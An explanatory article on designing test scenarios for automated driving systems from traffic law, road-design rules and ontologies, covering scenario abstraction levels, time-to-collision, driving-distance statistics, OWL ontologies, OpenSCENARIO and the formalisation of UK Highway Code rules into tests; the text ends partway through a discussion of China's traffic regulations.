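# Designing Test Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles from Domain Knowledge and Rules

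## What is a test scenario, and what does it mean to design one from knowledge?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and sensors that drive a vehicle without continuous human control. Developers test an ADS before it carries passengers and again when they change the software. They do this on public roads, on closed tracks and, most widely, in simulation. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose a difficult situation, set it up and check what the ADS does, rather than waiting for one to occur. One way to choose situations is to use existing knowledge about driving, such as traffic law, road design rules, the causes of past accidents and the conditions in which cameras and radar fail. Researchers call this knowledge-based scenario generation.

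### A car cuts in

In an ordinary motorway case, a vehicle with an ADS drives in the left lane at 30 m/s (108 km/h). In the right lane, a car is stuck behind a truck at 20 m/s, and the car's driver pulls out into the left lane 20 m ahead of the faster vehicle.

The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, a glossary from a body that maintains standard formats for driving simulation, allows several ego vehicles in one scenario, but most tests have one. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015) describes a scene as a snapshot of the road, the moving objects, the relations among them and what each road user represents about itself. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. For example, a car is behind a truck, then halfway across the lane marking, and then the ego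 vehicle brakes. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by broken parts, now includes close variants of both definitions.

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses "test case" to mean a scenario plus criteria for passing or failing it. For the cut-in, the obvious criterion is that the ego vehicle must not hit the car cutting in. A stricter one might also limit how hard the ego vehicle may brake, for the sake of the driver behind.

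Whether the cut-in belongs in the test programme depends on the operational design domain, or ODD (the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the developer means the ADS to drive). A motorway pilot's ODD includes a dry motorway but probably not a snowed-in country lane. However, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, know of no method that defines an ODD completely. If a crash follows another driver's bizarre manoeuvre, engineers may therefore disagree about whether the ADS fell short or the situation was outside its ODD.

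### From a sentence to a set of numbers

Hazard analysts describe scenarios in sentences, but a simulator needs a number for every quantity. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) examined the development process in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, concluded that no single notation could serve both purposes, and proposed describing scenarios at three levels of abstraction.

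A functional scenario is the description in words: on a two-lane motorway, a car pulls out from behind a truck into the ego vehicle's lane. The words come from an agreed vocabulary, so an engineer can make variants by swapping terms ("three-lane" for "two-lane", "curve" for "straight"). A logical scenario replaces each term with measurable parameters and gives each parameter a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value per parameter, and only at this level can a simulator run it. For the cut-in, with ranges chosen purely for illustration:

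| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of ego vehicle | 22–36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of car cutting in | 15–30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap as the car enters the lane | 5–60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of lane change | 2–6 s | 4 s |
| Lane width | 3.50–3.75 m | 3.75 m |

A logical scenario can include conditions as well as parameter ranges. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck around a motorway bend, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane must be greater than the car's. The cut-in needs the condition that the ego vehicle is faster, because the two speed ranges overlap and the gap closes only if it is. A designer may also attach a probability distribution to each range, or make one parameter depend on another, such as lane width on curve radius. Because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains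 infinitely many concrete ones. Even ten values for each of the five parameters above give 100,000 combinations.

The definition of a concrete scenario leaves unclear whether it fixes only the starting conditions or everything that then happens. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) gives the two meanings separate names. An attribute-level concrete scenario specifies the starting scene before the run, while a trajectory-level one is the full course of events and exists only afterwards. The distinction matters for testing because nobody can write down in advance what the ego vehicle will do. For example, the same 20 m gap may lead to gentle braking in one software version and a collision in the next. The paper also places an "abstract" scenario between the functional and logical levels. An abstract scenario states constraints in formal logic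 and belongs with the scenario languages, the formal notations that simulators can read.

### The software that the scenario tests

Engineers commonly divide an ADS into four modules. Perception takes in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range sensor) and outputs the surrounding objects with their positions and speeds. In the cut-in, it has to detect the car and its sideways motion.

Prediction estimates where each of those objects will go over the next few seconds. Here it should forecast a lane change from the car's slight drift towards the lane marking, ideally before the car crosses it.

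Planning chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed based on that forecast. The vehicle might brake or move to a free lane.

Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. It also corrects for deviations, for example when the tyres grip less than expected.

The number of modules varies between papers. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses three and includes prediction in planning. Using four modules, with prediction separate from planning, is more useful for testing because a late forecast and a poor response to a good forecast need different fixes.

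An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one neural network trained to map sensor data directly to a path or control commands. Some of these networks also output detected objects, but engineers cannot count on having a separate result to check at each stage. The same cut-in can test either design because a scenario describes the traffic, not the software.

An error in one module does not always affect how the vehicle drives. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, glare makes the camera software miss the vehicle ahead for a single frame, and the object tracker downstream very likely compensates. If the error does get past the tracker, the vehicle may fail to brake in time, but this causes harm only if the situation is already dangerous, such as a short gap at motorway speed. Glare is the triggering condition here, meaning the feature of the scenario that triggers the weakness.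 A designer who wants to expose this failure therefore needs to combine glare with a short gap.

### Why driving more miles does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative to designing test scenarios is to let the vehicle drive, count its crashes and compare the count with that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far the vehicle would have to drive for that comparison.

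Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of a mile without one. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is then Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no worse than F, the vehicle must complete enough clean miles that

C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With C = 0.95, the numerator is about −3.0 and the denominator about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far without a death.

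That is the minimum. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that a system is 20 per cent better than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

Fleets have since grown far larger than those Kalra and Paddock considered. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough to compare injury rates by distance driven. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed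 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These results are consistent with the 2016 formulas, since reported injuries are about seventy times as frequent as deaths and a large difference takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

So the distance argument has weakened for injuries. It still holds for deaths and for the first question a developer has to answer, which is whether software that has not yet driven anywhere is fit for release. Waymo pools miles from many software versions because separating them would reduce statistical power. This is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of its service, but the pooled figure cannot show whether the newest version is safe. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer makes the same objection, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far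 less than humans* (2026).

An average also hides rare conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the American road-safety regulator, says that Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones thirteen times in April and May 2026. The ADS had failed to recognise the zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles. Sataua writes that three more cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. By Waymo's account, nobody was hurt in the November incidents, so they don't count towards an injury rate. That rate is in any case compared with human drivers' only on surface streets.

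Testers can easily write down a row of cones across a freeway lane as a scenario and run it against every new release, but this doesn't guarantee that cars will handle construction zones safely. Waymo presumably tested its June update on construction zones before releasing it, and its cars still drove into one in November. The usefulness of such tests depends a lot on which construction zones the testers thought to build.

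### Which scenarios are worth running

Most cut-ins are harmless. If the car pulls out 60 m ahead at nearly the same speed, any working ADS can handle it, and engineers learn very little from running that test a thousand times. They want critical scenarios, in which the risk of an accident is high if the situation continues, and they need a numerical measure to identify them.

The commonest such number is time to collision, or TTC: the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed. Ding and colleagues give it for a vehicle that follows another as

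TTC = (x_lead − x_follow − l_lead) / (v_follow − v_lead),

where x is position, v is speed and l_lead is the length of the leading vehicle. The numerator is the gap between the bumpers, and the denominator is the speed at which it closes. In the concrete cut-in the gap is 20 m and the closing speed is 30 − 20 = 10 m/s, so TTC = 20 / 10 = 2 s.

With two seconds to collision, an ego vehicle that brakes at once must lose 10 m/s within 20 m. This takes a deceleration of 10² / (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop. If perception and prediction take a full second to register the car, the gap shrinks to 10 m and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s², which the tyres could not supply on ice.

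Time to collision (TTC) is defined only when the following car is faster than the one ahead, so two cars travelling at 30 m/s with 2 m between them have no TTC, even though light braking by the leading car could cause a crash. Engineers therefore use TTC alongside other measures, such as the deceleration needed to avoid a crash or the available stopping distance.

### Three families, and what counts as knowledge

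Ding and colleagues divide the methods for producing dangerous scenarios into three families, and the cut-in can come from any of them.

Data-driven methods start from recorded traffic. An engineer may replay a real cut-in from a test drive, shift it slightly, or train a generative model on many recordings and use it to generate new scenarios. The resulting scenarios resemble real traffic, but they include few dangerous moments because those are rare in the recordings.

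Adversarial methods choose scenarios based on how the ADS responds. An optimiser generates a cut-in, a simulator runs it, and the optimiser uses a risk score, such as closeness to a collision, to choose what to try next, perhaps a smaller gap or a more abrupt lane change. This finds failures efficiently, but a badly chosen score can lead the search to situations that would hardly ever happen on a road.

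Knowledge-based methods build scenarios from explicit rules, or use outside knowledge to constrain or guide a scenario generator. For example, a designer decides to test a car pulling out from behind a truck because the truck hides the car from the sensors, then works out which gaps and speeds make the scenario hard.

The knowledge comes from traffic law, road-design guidelines and engineers' experience. Traffic law requires a driver who changes lanes to leave room for others, so a designer can write both a lawful cut-in and an unlawful one. Road-design guidelines specify what the road may look like. Menzel and colleagues cite the German guidelines for constructing motorways, along with traffic regulations, as sources for the vocabulary of functional scenarios. Engineers also know from experience which conditions impair sensors, such as low sun shining into a camera.

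Accident records show which situations have hurt people. *A Survey of Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2024) describes a study that extracted frequent keywords for location, manoeuvre and triggering event from crash descriptions and recombined them into new functional scenarios. According to the survey, every scenario involved a crash and took place at or near a junction with traffic lights. Relying on these scenarios alone would therefore leave motorway cut-ins untested.

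Physics rules out some scenarios. A car that shifts one lane width, 3.75 m, in 0.3 s would need a sideways acceleration of about 17 times gravity, so an ADS's failure to avoid it is not evidence of a flaw. Over 4 s, the same shift takes about a tenth of gravity, which a car can achieve.

In current practice the families overlap. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can assign a concrete scenario from a recorded drive to an expert-defined logical scenario whose ranges contain its values. The 2024 survey describes scenario libraries that draw on all three families. Designers specify an ODD, recorded driving supplies the frequency of each situation, and an optimiser searches for the situations where frequency multiplied by difficulty is highest. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou,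 Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists rules, regulations, expert judgement and ontologies (machine-readable statements of what exists in traffic and how it relates) as inputs alongside driving and accident data. It also covers newer tools in which a large language model turns an engineer's written description of a cut-in into a script that a simulator can run.

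## How is knowledge about driving written down so that a computer can use it?

A program that assembles test scenarios must be given facts that an engineer already knows, such as that motorways have no pedestrian crossings and that a truck can hide a car. Engineers use two kinds of notation to write down such knowledge for a computer. An ontology defines which kinds of things exist in traffic and how they can relate to each other. A scenario language describes the course of one test in a form that a simulator can run.

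### A small ontology, written out

The ontologies in this section use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised so that computers could search web pages by meaning. OWL is based on description logic, a restricted form of logic in which a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows.

An ontology has two parts. The T-Box (terminological box) contains general statements about classes and relations, and the A-Box (assertional box) contains statements about particular things. In this example, a parked van hides a pedestrian from an approaching car:

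| | Statement | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Every van is a vehicle | Van ⊑ Vehicle |
| T2 | Every pedestrian is a vulnerable road user | Pedestrian ⊑ VulnerableUser |
| T3 | A hidden user is a vulnerable road user behind some vehicle | HiddenUser ≡ VulnerableUser ⊓ ∃behind.Vehicle |
| T4 | A hidden-user scene is a scene that contains a hidden user | HiddenUserScene ≡ Scene ⊓ ∃contains.HiddenUser |
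| T5 | No motorway has a pedestrian crossing | Motorway ⊓ ∃has.Crossing ⊑ ⊥ |
| A1 | v is a van | Van(v) |
| A2 | p is a pedestrian | Pedestrian(p) |
| A3 | p is behind v | behind(p, v) |
| A4 | s is a scene that contains p | Scene(s), contains(s, p) |

Here ⊑ means "is a kind of", ≡ means "is the same as" and ⊓ means "and". The expression ∃behind.Vehicle stands for everything that is behind at least one vehicle, and ⊥ is the class with no members.

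A reasoner is a program that derives new facts from these statements. From T1 and A1 it derives that v is a vehicle, and from T2 and A2 that p is a vulnerable road user. Given A3, p meets both conditions in T3, so p is a hidden user. From T4 and A4 the reasoner then derives that s is a hidden-user scene. To include buses, a designer adds one line, "every bus is a vehicle", without changing T3 or T4.

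The reasoner also finds contradictions. If the A-Box places a pedestrian crossing on a motorway, T5 makes the whole set of statements inconsistent, and a scenario generator can discard that scene.

OWL treats a missing statement as unknown, whereas an ordinary database usually treats it as false. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person in a carnival costume, whom perception software may fail to detect. The reasoner then has no pedestrian in its A-Box, but it does not conclude that the road is clear. The drawback is that a test designer who wants an empty lane has to state that it is empty, because leaving cars out of the description is not enough.

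### From a database to an ontology

Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, a German group, turned to ontologies after trying a database. They needed scenes for the safety analysis of a driverless protective vehicle that was to work on motorway hard shoulders, so they stored scene elements in a database and had a program combine them. Many of the resulting scenes were physically impossible or unreasonable because the database held no information about what its entries meant. The team handled this by writing exceptions into the program. As a result, some assumptions, such as which operating mode the vehicle could use on which part of the hard shoulder, were recorded only in the code, where anyone reviewing the safety case would have had to find them. The team concluded that the method would not scale to more complex scenes.

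Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, put the knowledge into an ontology. Much of it came from Germany's road construction guidelines, which include a standard motorway layout with two lanes, a hard shoulder and optional crash barriers. The description of the system narrowed the selection, since a vehicle that only uses hard shoulders needs no scenes without one. Experts supplied the links between guidelines, such as the fact that separate speed limits for each lane require at least three lanes in that direction. Knowledge of unlikely events and of real roads that deviate from the guidelines also comes from experts.

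To build scenes, the program first generates every road layout that the T-Box allows and infers which lanes are to the left or right of each other. Each lane has a set number of positions, and the program places vehicles in them in every combination. Rules then determine which manoeuvres each vehicle can make. For example, a car can change to the left if there is a lane on that side and the positions beside and ahead of the car in that lane are free. Finally, the program deletes forbidden combinations and pairs the rest with types of weather.

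The program used 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 rules to produce 1,016 scenes for one case, a three-lane motorway in good weather with three vehicles. It also produced 652 road set-ups without traffic, so combining every set-up with traffic would give an enormous number of scenes. Engineers can review the classes and rules instead of reading every scene, but one wrong rule affects every scene built with it.

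The method also misses some real situations. Its positions ignore vehicle length, so it cannot represent two motorcycles riding one behind the other alongside a single truck. A generator that deletes forbidden combinations can also remove useful test scenes. For example, two cars moving into the same gap is an invalid scene for normal driving, but Bagschik and colleagues point out that a tester looking for critical scenes could generate it on purpose.

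### Six layers of a road scene

To keep so many classes in order, Bagschik and colleagues sorted them into five layers, adapted from a four-layer model in a dissertation by Fabian Schuldt. Later authors added a sixth. By 2020 the model had appeared in several versions that put the same object on different layers. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, settled on one set of definitions and extended it to cities:

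| Layer | Contents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, a fallen tree |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, a tree as it falls |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, ice, wind, lighting |
| 6 | Digital information | State of a traffic light, radio messages between vehicles |

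Some objects are split across layers. A traffic light is on layer 1 because it stays where it is, but its current colour is on layer 6. A parked car is on layer 4, with the moving objects, because it could drive off.

The layers help a tester decide what to simulate. According to Scholtes and colleagues, a test of the planning module can leave out buildings and weather, which a test of perception needs. The model covers only what an observer could see or measure, not goals or expected behaviour. The construction zones that Waymo's cars drove into in 2026 belong on layer 3, which Bagschik and colleagues left out of their first implementation.

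### Adding what makes a situation dangerous

A list of objects by layer does not show which combinations are dangerous. Measures such as time to collision detect criticality late, when two road users are already close, so Westhofen and colleagues look for criticality phenomena, which are factors or combinations of factors that are associated with higher criticality and may be present much earlier. One example is a kindergarten beside the road at pick-up time.

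The group had a catalogue of about 300 such phenomena in ordinary language and formalised 16 of them in the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.). The ontology is a set of 26 OWL files based on the six layers, with additional modules for time, geometry, physics and perception.

Some phenomena have an exact definition. Heavy rain, for instance, is rain of at least 10 mm per hour. "Misconduct" is too broad to define exactly, so the ontology lists some sufficient conditions, such as driving at night without lights, and leaves the class open to others. For "vulnerable road user with access to the road", it gives a necessary condition, that the person is within 4 m of a drivable lane.

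Phenomena that develop over time need a rule that compares two scenes. In Germany, a cyclist who rides over a pedestrian crossing cannot claim the right of way that a pedestrian would have there. The rule for this phenomenon applies when all of the following are true:

- in one scene, a cyclist is on a lane not meant for vehicles, such as a pavement;
- in the next scene, the same cyclist is on a pedestrian crossing;
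- the crossing runs over a drivable lane with a driver on it;
- the driver's vehicle and the cyclist have intersecting paths.

To check the last condition, the program extends both directions of travel as straight lines and calculates how long each road user needs to reach the point where the lines cross. The two times must add up to less than 8 s and differ by less than 3 s. For example, a car 30 m from that point at 10 m/s needs 3 s, and a cyclist 8 m away at 4 m/s needs 2 s, so their paths count as intersecting.

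Every term in a rule must be defined through simpler terms, until the definitions use only terms that the data contain directly. A cyclist, for example, is a human mounted on a bicycle. If a recording lacks something, such as whether a car's indicator was on, the reasoner cannot recognise phenomena that depend on it.

Reasoning about driving scenes takes a lot of computation. Description logic cannot do trigonometry, so ordinary Python code first calculates which objects hide others and adds the results to the A-Box. The reasoner runs next, and the two alternate until no new facts appear. A busy city scene may contain 280 objects, so three scenes per second over 30 seconds give 25,200 entries (the paper prints ten times as many) and about 635 million pairs that might be related. The program therefore reasons over each scene separately, then compares scenes using only the entries that matter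 for rules about time. Even so, Westhofen and colleagues found that the reasoner, Pellet, took a great deal of time and memory, though they give no running times.

They tested the method on drone recordings of four junctions in Aachen. In one clip, a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian who steps out from behind parked vehicles. The program detected that the two were hidden from each other, that their relative speed was high and that they came close together. It did not report strong braking because the car's deceleration stayed just under the 4.61 m/s² threshold.

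A larger run covered 16 clips, about three minutes of traffic with 361 road users. The program found 114,922 instances of criticality phenomena, or 628 per scene. Most were hidden pieces of infrastructure such as lane markings, with between 13 and 48 per road user per scene. Strong braking was rare. A tester who asked for all scenes with a criticality phenomenon would therefore get nearly every scene, and the paper questions whether the definitions are specific enough. To save computing time, this run used only phenomena that the program can recognise within a single scene, so it did not test the cyclist rule.

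Researchers have done little to test whether the phenomena are associated with danger. Westhofen and colleagues compared pairs of one car and one pedestrian. The paths intersected in 7 of the 853 pairs with a blocked view and in 1 of the 533 pairs without one, a correlation of 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Eight intersections are too few to confirm or rule out a link. The comparison with time to collision covered only one clip, in which a blocked view preceded the closest approach.

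A.U.T.O. recognises phenomena in traffic that has already been recorded or simulated. This lets an engineer search recordings for hidden pedestrians, or check that a simulation run contained the situation it was supposed to test. The group left out the reverse task, generating a concrete scenario from an abstract class, because it would need a different design.

### Scenario languages

A simulator also needs to know when each road user acts. The most established format for this is OpenSCENARIO XML, in which ASAM structures a scenario as a storyboard. The storyboard contains stories, acts and manoeuvres, down to single events that start when a condition becomes true. The core of the cut-in from the previous section looks like this:

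```xml
<Event name="CutIn" priority="override">
  <Action name="MoveIntoEgoLane">
    <PrivateAction><LateralAction><LaneChangeAction>
      <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal"
                                dynamicsDimension="time" value="4"/>
      <LaneChangeTarget>
        <RelativeTargetLane entityRef="Ego" value="0"/>
      </LaneChangeTarget>
    </LaneChangeAction></LateralAction></PrivateAction>
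  </Action>
  <StartTrigger><ConditionGroup>
    <Condition name="GapReached" delay="0" conditionEdge="none">
      <ByEntityCondition>
        <TriggeringEntities triggeringEntitiesRule="any">
          <EntityRef entityRef="Ego"/>
        </TriggeringEntities>
        <EntityCondition>
          <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="Car"
              relativeDistanceType="longitudinal"
              freespace="true" rule="lessThan" value="40"/>
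        </EntityCondition>
      </ByEntityCondition>
    </Condition>
  </ConditionGroup></StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

The upper half describes the action, in which the car moves into the ego vehicle's lane over 4 s. The lower half starts that action once the gap between the two vehicles drops below 40 m. The threshold is 40 m because the designer wants a gap of 20 m when the car crosses the lane marking, about 2 s into the lane change, and the gap closes by 10 m every second. If the ego vehicle brakes as soon as the car begins to drift, the gap at the marking will be larger than 20 m.

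The file also identifies the road map and sets the vehicles' positions and speeds. The XML standard cannot record a test verdict and has only basic concepts for modelling drivers, so a tester has to add the pass criteria and any realistic reactions by other drivers separately.

In ASAM's second, higher-level language, OpenSCENARIO DSL ("domain-specific language"), the engineer states constraints and a tool chooses values that satisfy them. For example, the engineer can require that the car start in the lane to the right of the ego vehicle and end up in front of it with a gap of 5 to 60 m. One short file can describe a whole logical scenario. XML files also allow variation through declared parameters, but the designer still has to specify the triggers.

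In Scenic, a language from the University of California, Berkeley, the designer gives the gap a probability distribution and states requirements that every scene must meet. Each run then draws a new example. WMG-SDL, from the University of Warwick, has two levels. One is close to structured English, for readers such as regulators, and the other contains the detail that a simulator needs.

The two ASAM languages are not compatible, so a company with a library of XML scenarios cannot simply run it in a DSL tool. When the DSL first appeared, ASAM planned to merge them by the end of 2024, but it has since made them separate standards with independent version numbers. The current releases are DSL 2.2.0 (March 2026) and XML 1.4.0 (May 2026).

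### The cost of writing knowledge down

Writing down driving knowledge for a computer is mostly manual work, and an automated reasoner can check only part of it. In *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for how a car should behave at a German pedestrian crossing. From these rules, the reasoner infers that a pedestrian standing near the crossing intends to use it and that the car must stop. When the team placed the pedestrian between the car and the crossing, the reasoner no longer inferred an intention to cross, so the specified behaviour was to drive on, and the car hit the pedestrian. The rules were logically consistent, so a consistency check could not reveal this error. The team changed the rules so that the car stops for anyone on the pavement near a crossing, which is safer but would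 frustrate drivers behind it. They entered the contents of each scenario by hand and did not investigate how the effort grows with more scenarios.

A second problem is the number of competing vocabularies. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) compared 19 ontologies for automated driving. None covered every category the reviewers checked, and only four could describe the condition of the road surface. Some of the variation is deliberate. An ontology for combinatorial testing, in which a program combines parameter values, may describe a surface only as dry, slippery or icy to limit the number of combinations. A test of path planning needs the exact shape of the road.

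A shared ontology would reduce the duplication, and ASAM has drafted one called OpenXOntology. The download contains the ontology in OWL, reference documentation, a user guide and worked examples. The ontology covers roads, signs, roadworks, road users, weather and communication between vehicles, much like the six layers, but ASAM still lists it as a "Concept". The standards are slowly converging on common terms. For example, XML 1.4.0 aligned its categories of vehicles and pedestrians with those of other ASAM standards.

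Cui, Dicheva and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, measured how much the vocabularies differ. They used a language model's numerical representations of words to look for close matches to 495 concepts from ISO 34504, the international standard for categorising test scenarios. OpenXOntology had 51 close matches, their own ontology 39 and A.U.T.O. 10. The measure is rough because it depends on how similar the names are and on a cut-off that the team chose.

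Ontologies are easy to misread. The same paper reports a contradiction in A.U.T.O. because the ontology states that a cloud is part of the sky and that nothing can be both a cloud and a sky. These statements are compatible, just as a wheel is part of a car without being a car.

Old ontologies are also useful only if software can still process them. Westhofen and colleagues found in 2022 that many reasoners, the programs that draw inferences from ontologies, were no longer maintained, although Cui and colleagues could still obtain both A.U.T.O. and OpenXOntology in 2025.

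Language models can do some of the manual work. Cui and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract the 495 concepts from the ISO standard, and two people then checked the list. Their ontology also has more than 200 constraints, such as one that rules out a 110 km/h speed limit at a roundabout. Constraints are harder to produce than a list of terms, and the paper does not describe using a language model to write them. Today's models are much stronger and could probably draft many such constraints, with a reasoner to catch contradictions. Someone would still have to test the drafts against varied scenes, because a rule can be wrong without causing a contradiction, as Salem and colleagues' faulty crossing rule was.

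## How does a traffic rule become a test?

The condition in a traffic rule ("when a pedestrian is on the crossing") describes a situation for the test designer to build. The requirement ("drivers must stop") supplies the test oracle, the check for whether the ADS behaved correctly. Legislators wrote both parts for human readers, so neither contains all the numbers a simulator needs.

### Turning a rule around

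A group at the University of Warwick found a way to build the situation automatically. Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, took their rules from the UK Highway Code and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. An engineer picks out the terms in a rule that matter for driving, matches them to a standard vocabulary, cuts the rule down to its core and writes it in logic. The engineer does all of this by hand. The result has the form

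set-up ∧ conditions → required behaviour

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". One of the group's examples concerns a pedestrian standing in the ego vehicle's lane:

car(c) ∧ pedestrian(p) ∧ drive(d) ∧ lane(l) ∧ isOn(c, l) ∧ isOn(p, l) ∧ isFrontOf(p, c) → mustNot(c, d)

The first four terms are the set-up, which lists the things involved. The next three are the conditions: car and pedestrian are on the same lane, and the pedestrian is in front. The requirement is that the car must not drive forward. To get a scenario, the group swaps the conditions and the requirement:

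car(c) ∧ pedestrian(p) ∧ drive(d) ∧ lane(l) ∧ mustNot(c, d) → isOn(c, l) ∧ isOn(p, l) ∧ isFrontOf(p, c)

The group calls this a scenario rule. The ontology at first contains a car, a pedestrian and a lane, with no relations among them. The designer asserts that the car must not drive forward and runs the reasoner, which infers that the pedestrian is in the lane in front of the car. Another program then writes these relations out as a scenario.

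The scenario rule does not follow logically from the traffic rule. A car must also stop at a red light or a closed level crossing, so "the car must not drive" does not imply "there is a pedestrian in front of it". Inverting the rule keeps one sufficient condition and ignores the others, which is fine if the designer only wants one situation in which the rule applies.

Several inverted rules with the same requirement can cause trouble in one library. If one is about pedestrians and another about red lights, both apply when the designer asserts that the car must not drive, so the reasoner puts a pedestrian in the lane and turns the light red. An ADS that stops in this scene may have detected only the light. The designer therefore has to activate such rules one at a time, and the oracle has to use the original rule, not the inverted one.

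### From a treaty to a distance in metres

Article 21 of the Vienna Convention requires drivers to stop for pedestrians who are on a marked crossing or stepping onto it. The Highway Code's Rule 195 adds that drivers should look out for people waiting to cross. Bruto da Costa and colleagues reduced this to one formal rule: if a zebra crossing is ahead of the ego vehicle and a pedestrian is on it, the ego vehicle must stop. They then generated a logical scenario in WMG-SDL, the Warwick scenario language:

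| Element | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Road | Urban minor road, two lanes, left-hand traffic |
| Speed limit | 30 |
| Position of crossing | 10 to 20 m from the start of the road |
| Position of pedestrian | In the ego vehicle's lane, 10 to 20 m ahead |
| Direction the pedestrian faces | 85° to 95° relative to the ego vehicle |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 |

The group assumed these distances rather than taking them from the law, and says that users can change them. They strongly affect the result. If the speed limit is in miles per hour, as on British roads, a car at the limit is travelling at 13.4 m/s. To stop within 20 m it must brake at 13.4² / (2 × 20) = 4.5 m/s², which is hard but possible. To stop within 10 m it must brake at 9 m/s², which is close to the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road and leaves no time to react. A car may therefore fail at the short end of the range only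 because the test was impossible.

The formal rule is also narrower than its sources. It applies only when the pedestrian is already on the crossing, so it yields no test with someone waiting at the kerb or stepping off it. These cases are harder for an ADS because it has to predict what the person will do.

### Rules with several steps

Some rules govern a sequence of actions, and the situation can change between one action and the next. The Warwick group divides overtaking, as described in Rules 162 and 163 of the Highway Code, into three phases: pulling out, passing the slower vehicle and returning to the original lane. Each phase has its own conditions.

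For a rule with n conditions in sequence, the group builds n + 1 scenarios. All conditions hold in one of them, and each of the others breaks exactly one. Overtaking, with one set of conditions per phase, gives four:

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What a careful driver would do |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | Nothing | Overtake |
| Phase 1 broken | A car behind has already begun to overtake | Stay in lane |
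| Phase 2 broken | The overtaking lane is no longer clear | Drop back |
| Phase 3 broken | The overtaken car speeds up and closes the gap | Drop back, or wait for enough room |

The scenario in which nothing goes wrong is necessary because an ADS that never overtakes would pass the other three.

The number of scenarios depends on what the designer treats as one condition. The formal version of phase 1 has three conditions (the overtaking lane is clear, nobody behind is overtaking, and there is a suitable gap ahead of the slower vehicle), and phases 2 and 3 have two each. Breaking each of these seven conditions separately would take eight scenarios.

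The group's published example saves effort by breaking phases 1 and 3 in one scenario. A car behind the ego vehicle pulls out first, and later the overtaken car accelerates. But an ADS that handles phase 1 correctly stays in its lane and never reaches phase 3, so it is tested less completely than one that handles phase 1 badly. Using a separate scenario for each phase avoids this.

### Words that the law leaves open

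Under Rule 162 of the Highway Code, drivers should make sure there is a "suitable gap" in front of the vehicle they want to overtake. The Warwick formula expresses this as hasSuitableGap(u, true), without specifying a distance. A distance first appears in the generated scenario, where the overtaken car starts to close in once the ego vehicle is within 2 m of it. Another designer might choose 20 m and get a different test from the same rule.

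In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) had the same problem throughout China's road traffic regulations. They could write 57 of the 60 relevant provisions in a formal language. The three they could not formalize were Article 65, which requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff, and two provisions about mountain roads.

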